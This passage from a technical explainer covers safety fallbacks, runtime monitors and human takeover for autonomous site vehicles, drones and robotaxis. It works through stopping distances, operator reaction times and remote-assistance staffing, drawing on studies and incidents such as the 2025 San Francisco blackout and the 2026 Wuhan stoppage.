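D ≥ v·(T + t_b) + v²/2a + m

where T is the time between checks, t_b the time the brakes take to respond and m a safety margin. With 0.1 seconds each for T and t_b and a margin of 1 metre, a vehicle at full speed needs 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 metres. If the scanner measures 6.9 metres, the simple controller brakes now, because waiting for one more check would use up some of the margin. In normal operation the monitor rarely intervenes, since the AI starts braking with about 10 metres left.

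Adelard doubts that conventional software can take over an AI's task. Simplex largely avoids this difficulty because its simple controller only has to stop the vehicle, not drive it to its destination. The pattern therefore works only where stopping is acceptable. An engineer who uses it for a car on a motorway still has to deal with the risk that the stopping car will be hit from behind.

### What a monitor can detect

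Adelard groups monitors by whether they check the AI's inputs, its internal state or its outputs. Any of the three can trigger the switch, but each misses some failures.

An *environment monitor* checks that the inputs are within the range for which the AI was built. Simple quantities are easy to check, so the vehicle can use a light meter to detect when it is too dark. An unfamiliar scene, such as workers in a new kind of suit, is much harder to recognise. Researchers are developing *out-of-distribution detection* to do this by estimating whether an input differs from the training data. Adelard notes that all such methods assume the training data have the same distribution as the data in operation, and that in some cases better detection makes the AI's own answers less accurate. If the training pictures don't represent the site properly, the monitor has the same flaw it is meant to detect.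 Adelard concludes that designers should not rely heavily on these monitors at present.

A *health monitor* looks for signs that the model is uncertain or overloaded. Many models supply a confidence score. Developers may train the model to produce one, measure the strength of its output signal, or check whether similar inputs give similar answers. According to Adelard, the score almost always comes from the model or depends on its output, so a fault in the model can corrupt the score too. Missed objects are an even bigger problem, because a detector that doesn't find a worker usually reports nothing at that spot, which leaves no score to check. Ordinary measurements, such as the detector's time per picture or its answer to a test picture, are more dependable.

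A *behaviour monitor* checks the model's outputs against limits. Adelard's examples include interlocks on valves and geofencing, which uses location tracking to keep a vehicle inside a permitted area. Such limits are easy to verify, but they restrict what the AI can do. They also catch wrong actions better than failures to act. A speed limiter on the site vehicle would block a command to drive at 8 metres per second, but it would not stop a vehicle that keeps driving at 5 towards an undetected worker, so the laser scanner covers that case.

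Adelard also recommends distinguishing the region where the system is safe from the region where the AI is known to work well. Normal operating conditions should lie inside both. Suppose light fog makes the site vehicle's detector unreliable beyond 8 metres. The AI is no longer fully effective, but at 2 metres per second the vehicle needs only 1.6 metres to stop, including the distance it travels in the 0.4 seconds needed to confirm an obstacle. It can continue slowly until the fog clears. At 5 metres per second it would need 7 of those 8 metres, so the monitor should make it slow down.

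A monitor can be much stronger when a conventional program can check an answer before anyone uses it. For example, checking a proposed detour against a list of closed roads is much easier than finding a good detour. The vehicle can reject a bad proposal without any fallback because it hasn't acted on it yet.

Monitors also cause unnecessary stops. Steam can reflect a laser beam and look like a solid object. If each of the 40 vehicles had one false alarm in 50 hours of driving, the fleet would make 8 unnecessary stops in a ten-hour day, and each stop could surprise a driver behind. A designer can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor would then miss more real obstacles. Another option is to reduce the steam, for instance by moving a vent away from the road.

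### Why a drone needs a different fallback

When a drone loses its link, a multirotor can hover until its battery runs down, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving. The usual choices are to wait briefly for the link to return, fly home, fly to another landing place, or land at once. All of these need working flight control, and flying home also needs navigation and a route clear of obstacles.

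It also needs a reserve of energy. Suppose the chemical site uses a drone to inspect a pipeline 3 kilometres away. After losing the link, the drone hovers for 60 seconds, flies back at 10 metres per second and takes 60 seconds to land, so it needs enough battery for 7 minutes. With a headwind of 4 metres per second, the return flight takes 500 seconds instead of 300, and the drone needs enough battery for more than 10 minutes. It must keep checking its reserve while the link still works and turn back before it has too little left. As with the teleoperation ODD, the pilot may fly only where the drone can still land safely by itself.

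Landing at once is quicker. A drone descending at 3 metres per second from 400 feet (about 122 metres) reaches the ground in 41 seconds. But it lands on whatever is below, which at a chemical site might be a tank or a group of workers, so the designer needs a map of places where it is allowed to land.

US rules for flying drones beyond their pilot's sight are still changing. In August 2025 the regulator, the FAA, proposed rules for such flights at low altitude in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. The requirements are performance-based, meaning they describe what an operator has to achieve more than how. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*, operators would have to stay at or below 400 feet, take off from designated places with controlled access, and ensure robust communications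 coverage, particularly for handling lost links. Pilot Institute's *part 108 explained*, a training company's summary, adds that the drone itself should keep flying stably when equipment fails, partly because one person may be monitoring several drones.

A drone that returns without its pilot also has to avoid other aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that under the FAA's proposed rule, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones, but this would help little if the crewed aircraft's pilot doesn't see the drone. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. A transport department official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* expects it to be very close to the proposal, but an operator planning a fallback now should still check the final text.

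### Handing over to a person on site

Somebody may have to move a stopped machine. Tandon and colleagues note that emergency workers make decisions within seconds, yet they can override a robotaxi only by contacting the company's remote staff or through other manual procedures. The remote staff can't help when the link has failed. A person on site therefore needs controls on the machine that work without a network, including a way to release the brakes and a switch that prevents it from driving off by itself, as the haul trucks in Western Australia did. The designer also has to test whether that person can arrive and understand the situation in time.

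### The fallbacks for the site vehicles

The designer can now assign a fallback to each loss. The laser scanner and its monitor are additions to the earlier design.

| What is lost | What the vehicle does | What must still work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Site server | Drives on at normal speed | On-board detector and brakes |
| Link, while driving alone | Slows to 2 metres per second and stops at the next marked place | Detector, steering, stored map and brakes |
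| Link, while an operator drives | Makes a controlled stop | Timer and brakes |
| On-board detector | Brakes gently along its stored path, or fully if the scanner detects an object | Scanner, monitor, steering and brakes |
| Link and on-board detector | Makes the same stop, then waits for a site worker | The same parts, and local controls |
| Power | Springs apply the brakes | Springs and a manual brake release |

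If the server fails, the vehicle loses only the extra stops the server would have added, because the designer required the on-board detector to be safe enough on its own. If the detector fails while the link works, an operator may drive the vehicle at 1 metre per second, but only on stretches where the controlled stop is acceptable.

A vehicle that loses its link while driving alone can't continue for long, because its list of closed roads is valid for only a minute. At 2 metres per second, it covers 120 metres in that time, so the site team marks a stopping place at least every 100 metres, away from the tanks and wide enough for a fire engine to pass. The vehicle may still enter a road that has closed since the last update. A shorter validity period would reduce this danger but require more stopping places.

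## Checking whether a person can serve as the fallback

Two of the site vehicles' fallbacks depend on a person. If a vehicle's detector fails, an operator may drive it remotely, and if the link fails too, a worker has to go out to it. A designer would test the brakes before relying on them and should test the people as well, by asking four questions in order:

1. Can the person notice the problem?
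2. Can the person understand it well enough to choose the right action?
3. Can the person act before somebody gets hurt?
4. Can the person still do the task by hand?

If operators succeed at each of the four steps 95% of the time, given that they completed the earlier ones, the whole sequence works only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time.

A person can be a good fallback for stopping a vehicle but a poor one for driving it. To press a stop button, an operator only needs to suspect that something is wrong. To drive past the trench, the operator has to know whether the picture is current, where the road ends and whether the vehicle will still brake by itself.

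### Noticing and understanding

Adelard divides the handling of an AI error into steps. The first is a concern that something may be wrong, which the operator may have to pass on to somebody who can investigate. People then confirm that there is an error, look for its cause, stop it from doing more harm and correct it. On the site, stopping the vehicle should come before looking for the cause. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system when they are uneasy, even if nothing turns out to be wrong. A manager who complains about every unnecessary stop will teach operators to wait until they are sure.

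In Adelard's view, current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output. Operators therefore need other information, such as the state of the system, any recent changes to it and its operating conditions. For a site vehicle, the screen could show the age of the picture, the software version and whether the detector, scanner and brakes are each working.

Even an operator who has all this information may not use it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a failure of judgement in the moment. The paper is one of several letters to a medical journal about a study with the same title. The study concerned endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, and an AI that marks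 possible growths on their screen.

People may also search less carefully when they expect help. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes over a shorter distance and mistook normal tissue for growths more often when the AI was on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite a similar experiment in which doctors reading breast X-rays detected significantly less when they expected AI support. Budzyń and colleagues regard both experiments as early evidence that needs confirming with outcomes that matter to patients. Neither experiment involved people watching vehicles for hours, so a designer can use them to understand the mechanism but not to estimate the size of its effect at the site.

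The designer can measure automation bias on the site by showing operators some proposals that are deliberately wrong. If the server suggests 100 detours a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe, an operator would see a real error only about once every ten days, which is too rare to measure how many errors get through. The designer could add 50 false proposals over several months and block the vehicles from carrying them out. If the operators caught all 50, the true miss rate could still be almost 6%, at a 95% confidence level. The false proposals also have to be rare, because operators who expect frequent errors will check more carefully than usual.

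### Acting in time

Researchers define *takeover time* as the time from a request or a visible hazard until the person brakes, steers or presses a button. A designer has to compare the available time with the whole distribution of takeover times, because the slow responses cause the accidents.

Takeover times are often roughly *lognormal*, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most responses fall near the median, and a few take much longer. If m is the median, s the standard deviation of the logarithms and B the time available, the share of takeovers that come too late is

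P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(B/m)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a median of 3 seconds, s = 0.5 and a budget of 6 seconds. Then ln(2)/0.5 = 1.39, and about 8% of takeovers come too late. The mean in this case is 3.4 seconds, so a designer who looked only at the mean would think there was plenty of time. A remote link that adds 0.3 seconds leaves 5.7 seconds and raises the share to about 10%. More variation between people does greater damage. With s = 0.7 and no link delay, 16% would be late.

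These assumptions are close to what experiments have found. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from automated cars. The average take-over time across 520 groups was 2.72 seconds. In the studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal distribution that ratio equals exp(s²/2), which gives s ≈ 0.48.

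The group averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where nobody had to hurry. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), a later analysis of the same data, found no other group average above 8.7 seconds. Individuals can be much slower than their group's average. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers, so averages are of little use for understanding them.

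Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments. The table gives the average change in mean takeover time.

| Condition | Change |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Visual side task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| An alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
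| Alert by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

If holding a phone added 1.33 seconds to the mean in the example, and s stayed the same, about 23% of takeovers would be late instead of 8%. Banning phones at the operators' desks would therefore help more than removing the 0.3-second link delay.

People also respond faster when they have less time. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds and in 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how urgent the situation seems, so a designer has to measure it with the time limit of the real hazard. A fast response isn't necessarily a good one. Other reviews concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and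 that 10 seconds seems adequate.

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, cites 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with mean takeover times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. It warns that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

The danger can also keep growing after the person has taken over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) recorded drivers on ordinary roads using systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. For these, they compared the *time to collision*, the time until the vehicles would meet if neither changed speed, in the five seconds before and after the system switched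 off. It was lowest after the switch-off in 78.5% of cases. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. If a designer reserved another 1.2 seconds of the 6-second budget for this, 17% of takeovers would be late.

The next table applies the assumed distribution to a site operator who has to stop a vehicle for a person 12 metres ahead.

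| Vehicle speed | Time to act | Late with no link delay | Late with 0.3 s link delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.4 s | 94% | 98% |
| 2 m/s | 5.6 s | 11% | 13% |
| 1 m/s | 11.8 s | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every operator responds eventually. An operator may be away from the desk or busy with another vehicle. If that happened in 2% of cases, at least 2% of responses would be late, however slowly the vehicle moved. In the tests, the designer has to count missing responses as well as slow ones.

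Subtracting 0.3 seconds also accounts only for the delay before the operator's first action. When the operator drives remotely, every later steering correction takes effect late as well. The results from Zhang and colleagues don't measure how well people cope with this, since their participants took over a vehicle they were sitting in, real or simulated. The designer has to test remote drivers over the site's own link, including at times when it is slow.

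To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of takeovers are late, the designer would need 299 tests with no late takeovers. Two operators who took 150 tests each would get much faster with practice, judging by the table of conditions, so their results would not show how someone responds to a first real failure after months without incident. The designer should therefore record each operator's first unannounced test separately.

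### Keeping the skill

An operator who notices a problem in time may no longer be good at the manual task. The study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that regular use of AI can weaken manual skill. It measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6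 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate in the second period was 25.3%.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the doctors' workload may have been the cause, since the number of examinations rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues list this increase among their limitations and explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the clinics to see more patients from the waiting list. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to their usual level after an unusually good period. There was no sign of a fall in the number of advanced adenomas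 per examination.

It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues reject the idea that time alone explains the result, arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months. But the same argument makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas. Their other explanation, that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, better fits a change over three months. The distinction matters to a designer because practice can restore a lost skill, while an operator who has stopped paying attention may need a different kind of task or a clear signal that the AI is off.

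Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall. Their 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the less experienced, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal, and the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods after adjusting for differences between patients.

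The two results are less contradictory than they look. Pedersen and colleagues' confidence interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Those doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after it had been permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once people stop using the AI.

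A fallback operator is in the same position as the Polish doctors, because a link or a model usually fails while people are using it every day. A recovery of skill some weeks after the AI has gone would come too late. The Polish study's question is therefore more relevant, even though the Norwegian study has the stronger design. In their published reply to van de Sande and colleagues and the other correspondents, the Polish researchers call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to determine whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A designer shouldn't assume either that the site will see a loss of 6 percentage points or that manual skill will stay the same.

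### How much oversight a function needs

Adelard names three main factors that determine how much human oversight an AI needs and what form it can take.

- **How critical the function is.** Oversight should be in proportion to the harm a failure could do and to how well the rest of the system can tolerate it. For some highly critical functions, Adelard expects that AI won't be an option at all.
- **How autonomous the AI is.** The more it does by itself, the harder it is for a person to detect and control its failures. Oversight of a system that decides in real time may amount to reading logs and carrying out periodic checks.
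- **What the interface allows.** This includes the screens as well as procedures and records. An operator can investigate a strange output only if the system keeps the data behind it.

The first two factors can conflict, because a function that is both critical and fast needs the most supervision but is the hardest for a person to supervise. Braking for a worker on the site is such a function, so the vehicle does it by itself and people only review the records afterwards. Approving a detour is less urgent, so an operator has time to check each one. A person can read the finished plan for tomorrow's routes before the vehicles set off, so nobody has to watch the AI make it.

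Adelard considers the most realistic choice for nuclear sites to be *human-in-the-loop* oversight, where a person mediates all or key decisions. For more critical uses, or while a new system is on trial, it suggests an AI that acts only on request. These arrangements suit the detours well, but they offer no protection if the operator approves everything, which is why the tests with false proposals matter.

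### When people make a good fallback

People often fail for different reasons than the detectors do, and they can deal with situations that nobody had planned for. A person would probably recognise at once the worker in a new protective suit whom both detectors miss. These are reasons to include people, even though the evidence so far might suggest leaving them out.

People have also successfully taken over from machines in practice. At the mine in Western Australia, a haul truck drove off unexpectedly, and a worker climbed into the cab and took control. In Austin, emergency workers steered a robotaxi out of an ambulance's way. In both cases, people used controls on the vehicle itself and could see the problem directly.

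Wang and Zhou examined a larger sample of 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off. Takeovers were also more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking would predict, which suggests that drivers were responding to real danger. The recordings include only cases in which someone took over, so they can't show how often a driver should have done so and didn't. They also can't show how many takeovers prevented a crash. These drivers had to watch the road throughout, which the operators of 40 vehicles can't do.

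A person is more likely to rescue a failing system if its design includes an explicit trigger, so that they don't have to discover the problem themselves. For example, a site vehicle whose detector fails should sound an alarm in the control room and show what has stopped working. The procedure should also name who may take the AI out of service, so that the operator doesn't have to ask permission while a vehicle is moving.

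Enough time is the second, and a designer can gain it by slowing or stopping the vehicle before calling anyone.

The last is practice. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that people can safely practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, as long as the organisation preserves the skills it will need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it.

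### Drills at the chemical site

The designer applies the four questions to each task that people have in the design.

| Task | Notice and understand | Time | Manual skill | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stops a vehicle for a worker 12 metres ahead | Only if watching that screen | 1.4 seconds | One button | Do not rely on it |
| Operator stops a vehicle for a gas leak 200 metres ahead | Alarm names the road | 39 seconds | One button | Rely on it, if someone is always at the desk |
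| Operator drives a vehicle whose detector has failed | Alarm, and a picture that shows its age | 11.8 seconds at 1 m/s for an obstacle 12 metres ahead | Remote driving | Rely on it only with regular practice |
| Worker takes local control of a stopped vehicle | Control room gives its last position | 10 minutes | Handheld controller | Rely on it, if a trained worker is on every shift |

The two driving tasks need drills because neither is part of an ordinary day. Each operator could drive a vehicle remotely for 20 minutes a week on an empty stretch of road, which would take about 17 hours a year. Every few months, the site manager could also switch off a stopped vehicle's detector without warning and time how long an operator takes to get it moving safely. The drill should include a frozen picture, since the controlled stop doesn't detect that failure by itself.

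A drill is useful only if the designer acts on a bad result. If an operator takes too long or drives too close to the trench, the designer can provide more practice or lower the speed limit, then repeat the test. If neither helps, the operator can't serve as the fallback for that task, and the vehicle has to stay where it is until a worker arrives.

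## Planning remote help for a whole fleet

Drills test an operator with one vehicle in trouble, so an operator who passes every drill may still fail as a fallback when 40 vehicles need help on the same day. The designer therefore has to work out how long vehicles wait for an operator when many need one at once.

### The queue at the chemical site

Suppose each request takes an operator 2 minutes, so the two operators can answer 60 an hour. On a normal day, each vehicle runs for about two hours between requests, and the whole fleet makes about 20 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and vary in length in the way queueing models usually assume, the average wait is 13 seconds.

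On a cold morning, steam drifts across most of the roads, and each vehicle now runs for only 10 minutes before it needs help. The operators still answer one request a minute, so each of the 40 vehicles gets help once every 40 minutes. A vehicle spends 10 of those minutes running, 2 with an operator and 28 waiting. At any moment, about 10 vehicles are moving and 30 are standing still.

A vehicle that never had to wait for help would need 2 minutes of an operator's time in every 12. Forty such vehicles would need 40 × 2/12 = 6.7 operators, so the site would need at least seven even if requests never bunched. The next table allows for random bunching.

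| Operators | Average wait | Vehicles standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 minutes | 30 |
| 4 | 8 minutes | 20 |
| 7 | 46 seconds | 9 |
| 10 | 3 seconds | 7 |

With ten operators, nearly every stationary vehicle already has an operator helping it. But the table assumes that vehicles run into trouble independently. If a gas alarm stopped all 40 at once, the last would wait 10 minutes even with seven operators.

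With two operators, half the fleet is standing still about 11 minutes after the steam arrives. Once the steam has gone and the vehicles again run for two hours between requests, the operators need about 35 minutes to clear the backlog.

Short waiting times on normal days are not evidence that a company has enough operators for a disturbance that affects the whole fleet, especially if the fleet is large. A company with 400 such vehicles could employ 10 operators, half as many per vehicle as the chemical site, and still answer within about 5 seconds on a normal day, because random peaks in requests even out across many vehicles. In a fleet-wide disturbance, the peaks would not even out, and about 350 of the 400 vehicles would stand still.

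### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut of 20 December 2025 began with a substation fire and affected more than 130,000 customers, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

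Under Waymo's rules, a vehicle that asks a remote worker about a dark traffic signal waits until somebody answers. At a hearing recorded in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer said that the company had set these rules early in its deployment, deliberately making vehicles more likely to ask, and that the rules had worked in smaller outages.

They also worked for the first hours of this one. Some traffic lights were out from noon, but the vehicles had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers came late and some vehicles stood waiting at intersections. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told the vehicles to park or return to their depots. It had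 already been calling cars back for almost three hours because its own facilities had lost power.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) stressed the 7,000-plus dark traffic signals that the company's vehicles had crossed, but the filing also reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the vehicle needed outside help to proceed. More than 96% of these ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour. The filing doesn't give the number of requests or the time each took, so an outsider can't repeat the queue calculation for Waymo's fleet.

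Most stops ended without anyone moving the car, but SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that at least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff also struggled to reach the company, and one spent nearly an hour on hold, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*.

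Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its entire fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*. The Cyprus Mail put that fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles in December, so there is about one worker for every 36 vehicles, compared with one for every 20 at the chemical site. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a weaker source, places the workers in the United States and the Philippines, with average delays of about 150 and 250 milliseconds respectively. For workers who only advise the car, these delays are negligible compared with a wait of several minutes.

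CBS News also reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo says the requests arrived, but there were too many for staff to answer promptly. Both accounts could be partly true, since a power cut can weaken a mobile network, but a network failure alone can't explain why so many requests reached the staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the event, Smith suggested two other possibilities: the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or the company may have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests. He had noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request achieves nothing until someone has dealt with the car in front of it.

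Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which makes vehicles there send fewer requests. Marking the region once replaces many separate answers from remote workers and leaves most of the decisions to the vehicles.

Regulators have had to rely largely on Waymo for the facts. At the January hearing, which the judge said was for gathering information, the company declined to say how many vehicles had stopped, since it considered the number confidential. It published the number three weeks later. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, conceded in its comments that San Francisco's records can't fully show the effect on emergency services. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later barred Waymo from freeways, but the reason was that its vehicles had driven through construction zones,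 according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

The stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 looked similar from the street. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), reports began at 8:57 p.m., and Baidu had more than 1,000 vehicles in the city. Some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

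One passenger who pressed the emergency button got through in about ten seconds to someone who blamed a network fault (FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026)). Another pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone picked up (凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)). Passengers' calls form another queue, which fills at the same time as the queue of requests from the vehicles themselves.

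Nobody has officially established the cause. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, states that the vehicles lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed stop. It also reports several rear-end collisions. According to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause by late July. FintecDaily found the same in September, although a city official had promised in April to publish the findings. By September the service was running again in a few outer districts.

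If the cloud explanation is right, more remote staff would not have got the Wuhan cars moving. In San Francisco, a second network might only have delivered more requests to the same 70 people. Robotaxis froze in both cities, but a designer needs to know why they froze in each before copying a remedy.

A third kind of shortage, of recovery crews, appeared in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. After the fireworks, dozens of Waymo vehicles got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Waymo blamed the congestion. Its employees and the fire department took several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars, according to Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Remote workers cannot move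 a car with an empty battery, so those cars needed crews on site.

The chemical site has the same weakness. In its handover table, a request that no operator answers goes to a site worker, who has up to 10 minutes to take local control. That works for one vehicle, but if 30 have stopped and each takes 10 minutes, a single worker needs five hours.

### Five ways to shorten the queue

**Fewer requests.** Two operators can in principle keep up with 40 vehicles if each vehicle runs for at least 38 minutes between requests, because the fleet then makes at most 60 requests an hour. If each vehicle made one request an hour, the average wait would be about a minute. The easiest requests to remove are the ones many vehicles make for the same reason. If steam covers the north road, an operator can judge it once and mark the road for all of them, as Waymo's staff now do for a blackout. A second person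 should check the mark, because a mistake would affect every vehicle at once.

Other requests disappear only if the vehicle decides for itself. The designer can compare what the vehicle proposed in past requests with what the operator chose. If they agreed in all of 1,000 cases, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, 7,000 dark signals in one day would lead to 21 wrong decisions. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong decision can do, which ranges from a needless wait at an empty crossing to a fatal collision with a bus.

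**Surge staffing.** Extra operators have to reach their desks within minutes, because half the site's fleet stops in the first 11 minutes. If five more people arrived after half an hour, about 28 vehicles would already have stopped, and the enlarged team would need another 15 minutes to reduce that number to 10. Waymo says it has strengthened its surge staffing but, according to Blasting News, has given no numbers. It has also put incident managers on standby for big events such as the Super Bowl (世界新聞網's *停電應變失靈 Waymo認車隊停擺1600次*). Standby for scheduled events doesn't cover unplanned ones such as a substation fire.

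Reserve staff also need regular practice, like other fallback operators. Even Waymo's regular workers make mistakes. Blasting News cites a case, reported by the US transport safety board, in which one of them told a robotaxi to pass a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

**Parking part of the fleet.** When Waymo suspended its service, it reduced the number of vehicles that could request help. The site can do this earlier and park only some of its vehicles. In the steam, two operators have enough time for at most 12 vehicles. If the site parks the other 28, between 8 and 9 of the 12 are moving on average and 3 or 4 are standing. With all 40 on the road, 10 are moving and 30 are standing, many of them in the way. The site therefore gets almost as much work done with most of the fleet parked.

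A vehicle can have a time limit, say five minutes, after which it stops waiting for an operator and acts alone. But a decision that needed a person at the start still needs one five minutes later. Many vehicles would also reach the limit during the same disturbance, so the human check would disappear just when conditions were most unusual. The time limit is safe only if it leads to an action that never needed approval, such as driving back to the last marked stopping place. A late answer from an operator must then have no effect.

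**Separate networks** help when the link has failed, provided they don't share masts or a power supply, but they don't give an operator more time.

| Remedy | If staff are overloaded | If the link is lost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Helps | Helps | The vehicle gets rare cases wrong |
| Surge staffing | Helps if people arrive within minutes | No help | Unpractised operators |
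| Parking part of the fleet | Helps | Helps only if vehicles can park without a command | Stopping places fill up |
| Time limit | Clears the road | Clears the road | Vehicles act alone in unusual conditions |
| Separate networks | No help | Helps | Hidden shared parts |

### Should regulators set rules for remote help?

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued after the blackout that the federal government should regulate remote operations and ensure that companies have backup operators for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake. Both told the Cyprus Mail that companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After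 SF Power Outage*, Koopman also called the blackout an "operational management failure", which places the fault in planning rather than in the driving software.

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that required new rules, because its vehicles had handled the vast majority of dark signals and it had already made improvements. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued to CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that regulators had caused the trouble by requiring one. He said less human interference would make things safer.

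Waymo's remedy is mainly to ask people less often, which partly supports Riggs. But a regulator's requirement that cars have a connection doesn't explain why a car should wait at an intersection for an answer, and Waymo's lawyer described the confirmation rules as the company's own.

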